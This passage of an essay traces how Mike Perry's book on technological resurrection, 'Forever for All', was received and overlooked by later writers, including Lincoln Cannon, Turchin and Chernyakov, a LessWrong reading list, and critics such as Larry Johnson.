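Lincoln Cannon, who knew Perry from the Association's early years, remembers him as an atheist who took Mormon thought seriously. He says Perry sometimes argued that technological resurrection would be compatible with religious hopes and would also fulfil them. Perry advised the Association and attended its twentieth-anniversary retreat the weekend before he died. Cannon's tribute, which ends with "See you in the resurrection", doesn't mention *Forever for All*. The ideas he recalls, especially the later theory of parallel recreation, come from Perry's talks and conversation.

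Even sympathetic readers could misunderstand Perry's proposal. The biographical note for his 2012 talk credits him with the idea that a future superintelligence could resurrect everyone through simulations and "information-recovery techniques". That idea is closer to quantum archaeology, the hope of working out the lost past from traces in the present, than to what Perry proposed, and he rejects quantum archaeology in the talk.

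### Later writing on technological resurrection

The book seems to have had little influence on some later writers about reviving the dead. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov set out to list every known method that does not contradict current science. They credit Fedorov with the idea of collecting the atoms of the dead, Ettinger with cryonics, and Tipler with simulating all possible humans, but their reference list does not include Perry.

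The omission is surprising because they describe a method close to his, which uses a quantum random generator to fill the gaps in what is known about a dead person. They credit it to Paul Almond, who wrote about it in 2006, but Perry's book had already defended resurrection by guesswork, and his later parallel recreation is nearly the same procedure.

Turchin and Chernyakov also address a problem Perry leaves open. If people in each world guess at random, any particular dead person returns in only a small share of the worlds. They propose "acausal trade", in which people in parallel worlds who cannot communicate still cooperate, because each group expects the others to reason as it does. People in one world revive another world's dead and rely on people elsewhere to revive their own. Turchin and Chernyakov think this could resurrect everyone without reducing the share of worlds in which each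 person exists. It would require a great deal of trust, since nobody could verify that people in other worlds were cooperating.

They are more cautious than Perry about identity. They say that nobody can yet settle whether an exact copy of a person would be that person, so people should preserve as much as they can and rule nothing out. They think cryonics has the best chance of working because it needs the fewest assumptions. Perry also recommends cryonics, though he is more confident about what would happen without it.

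A reading list on the forum LessWrong gives a similar impression. In *What information on (or relevant to) modal immortality do you recommend?*, Mati_Roy (2020) asked for information on the idea that a person survives because some possible world always contains a continuation of them. The nine pieces Mati_Roy had already found include "Cryonics without freezers", on resurrection in a very large universe, but not *Forever for All*. Two examples can't show that nobody cited Perry, but they suggest that people interested in exactly his subject could easily miss his book.

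### Johnson's exposé and a rare critic

Perry's most hostile critic was Larry Johnson, a former paramedic who became Alcor's chief operating officer and later attacked the organisation in *Frozen* (2009), written with Scott Baldyga. Ben Best replied in *Comments on an Anti-Cryonics Book*, published in the cryonics magazine *The Immortalist* in November 2009. He says that Johnson subjects Perry to "merciless ridicule" throughout but never mentions *Forever for All*.

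Best was a cryonicist too, though he said he was not speaking for the Cryonics Institute, another cryonics organisation. He objected to Johnson's portrait of the Venturists, the society in which Perry was a minister, as elitists who thought themselves a chosen people. Best said that Perry writes the complete opposite in *Forever for All*. He is right about the book, but what the book teaches is not evidence of how the Venturists behaved. Johnson's accusations concern Alcor and the people around it, and do not affect Perry's argument about resurrection.

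One critic, Rick, attacks the book directly in *Rick to GeminiAI*, a post on a personal message board. He says that Perry dismissed quantum physics and wanted to rebuild the dead by Fedorov's Newtonian methods, but Perry gives up Fedorov's method and relies heavily on quantum mechanics. Rick then had Google's chatbot Gemini expand and tighten his text, and the mistake remained. His alternative, in which consciousness is primary, is much further from ordinary physics than anything in the book.

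Rick also remarks that Perry's enthusiasm for Fedorov never really caught on in cryonics, although he thinks it should have. This claim is more plausible, because Lemler mentions Fedorov only in passing, and the Cryonics Society praises the book as a defence of cryonics without mentioning raising all the dead.
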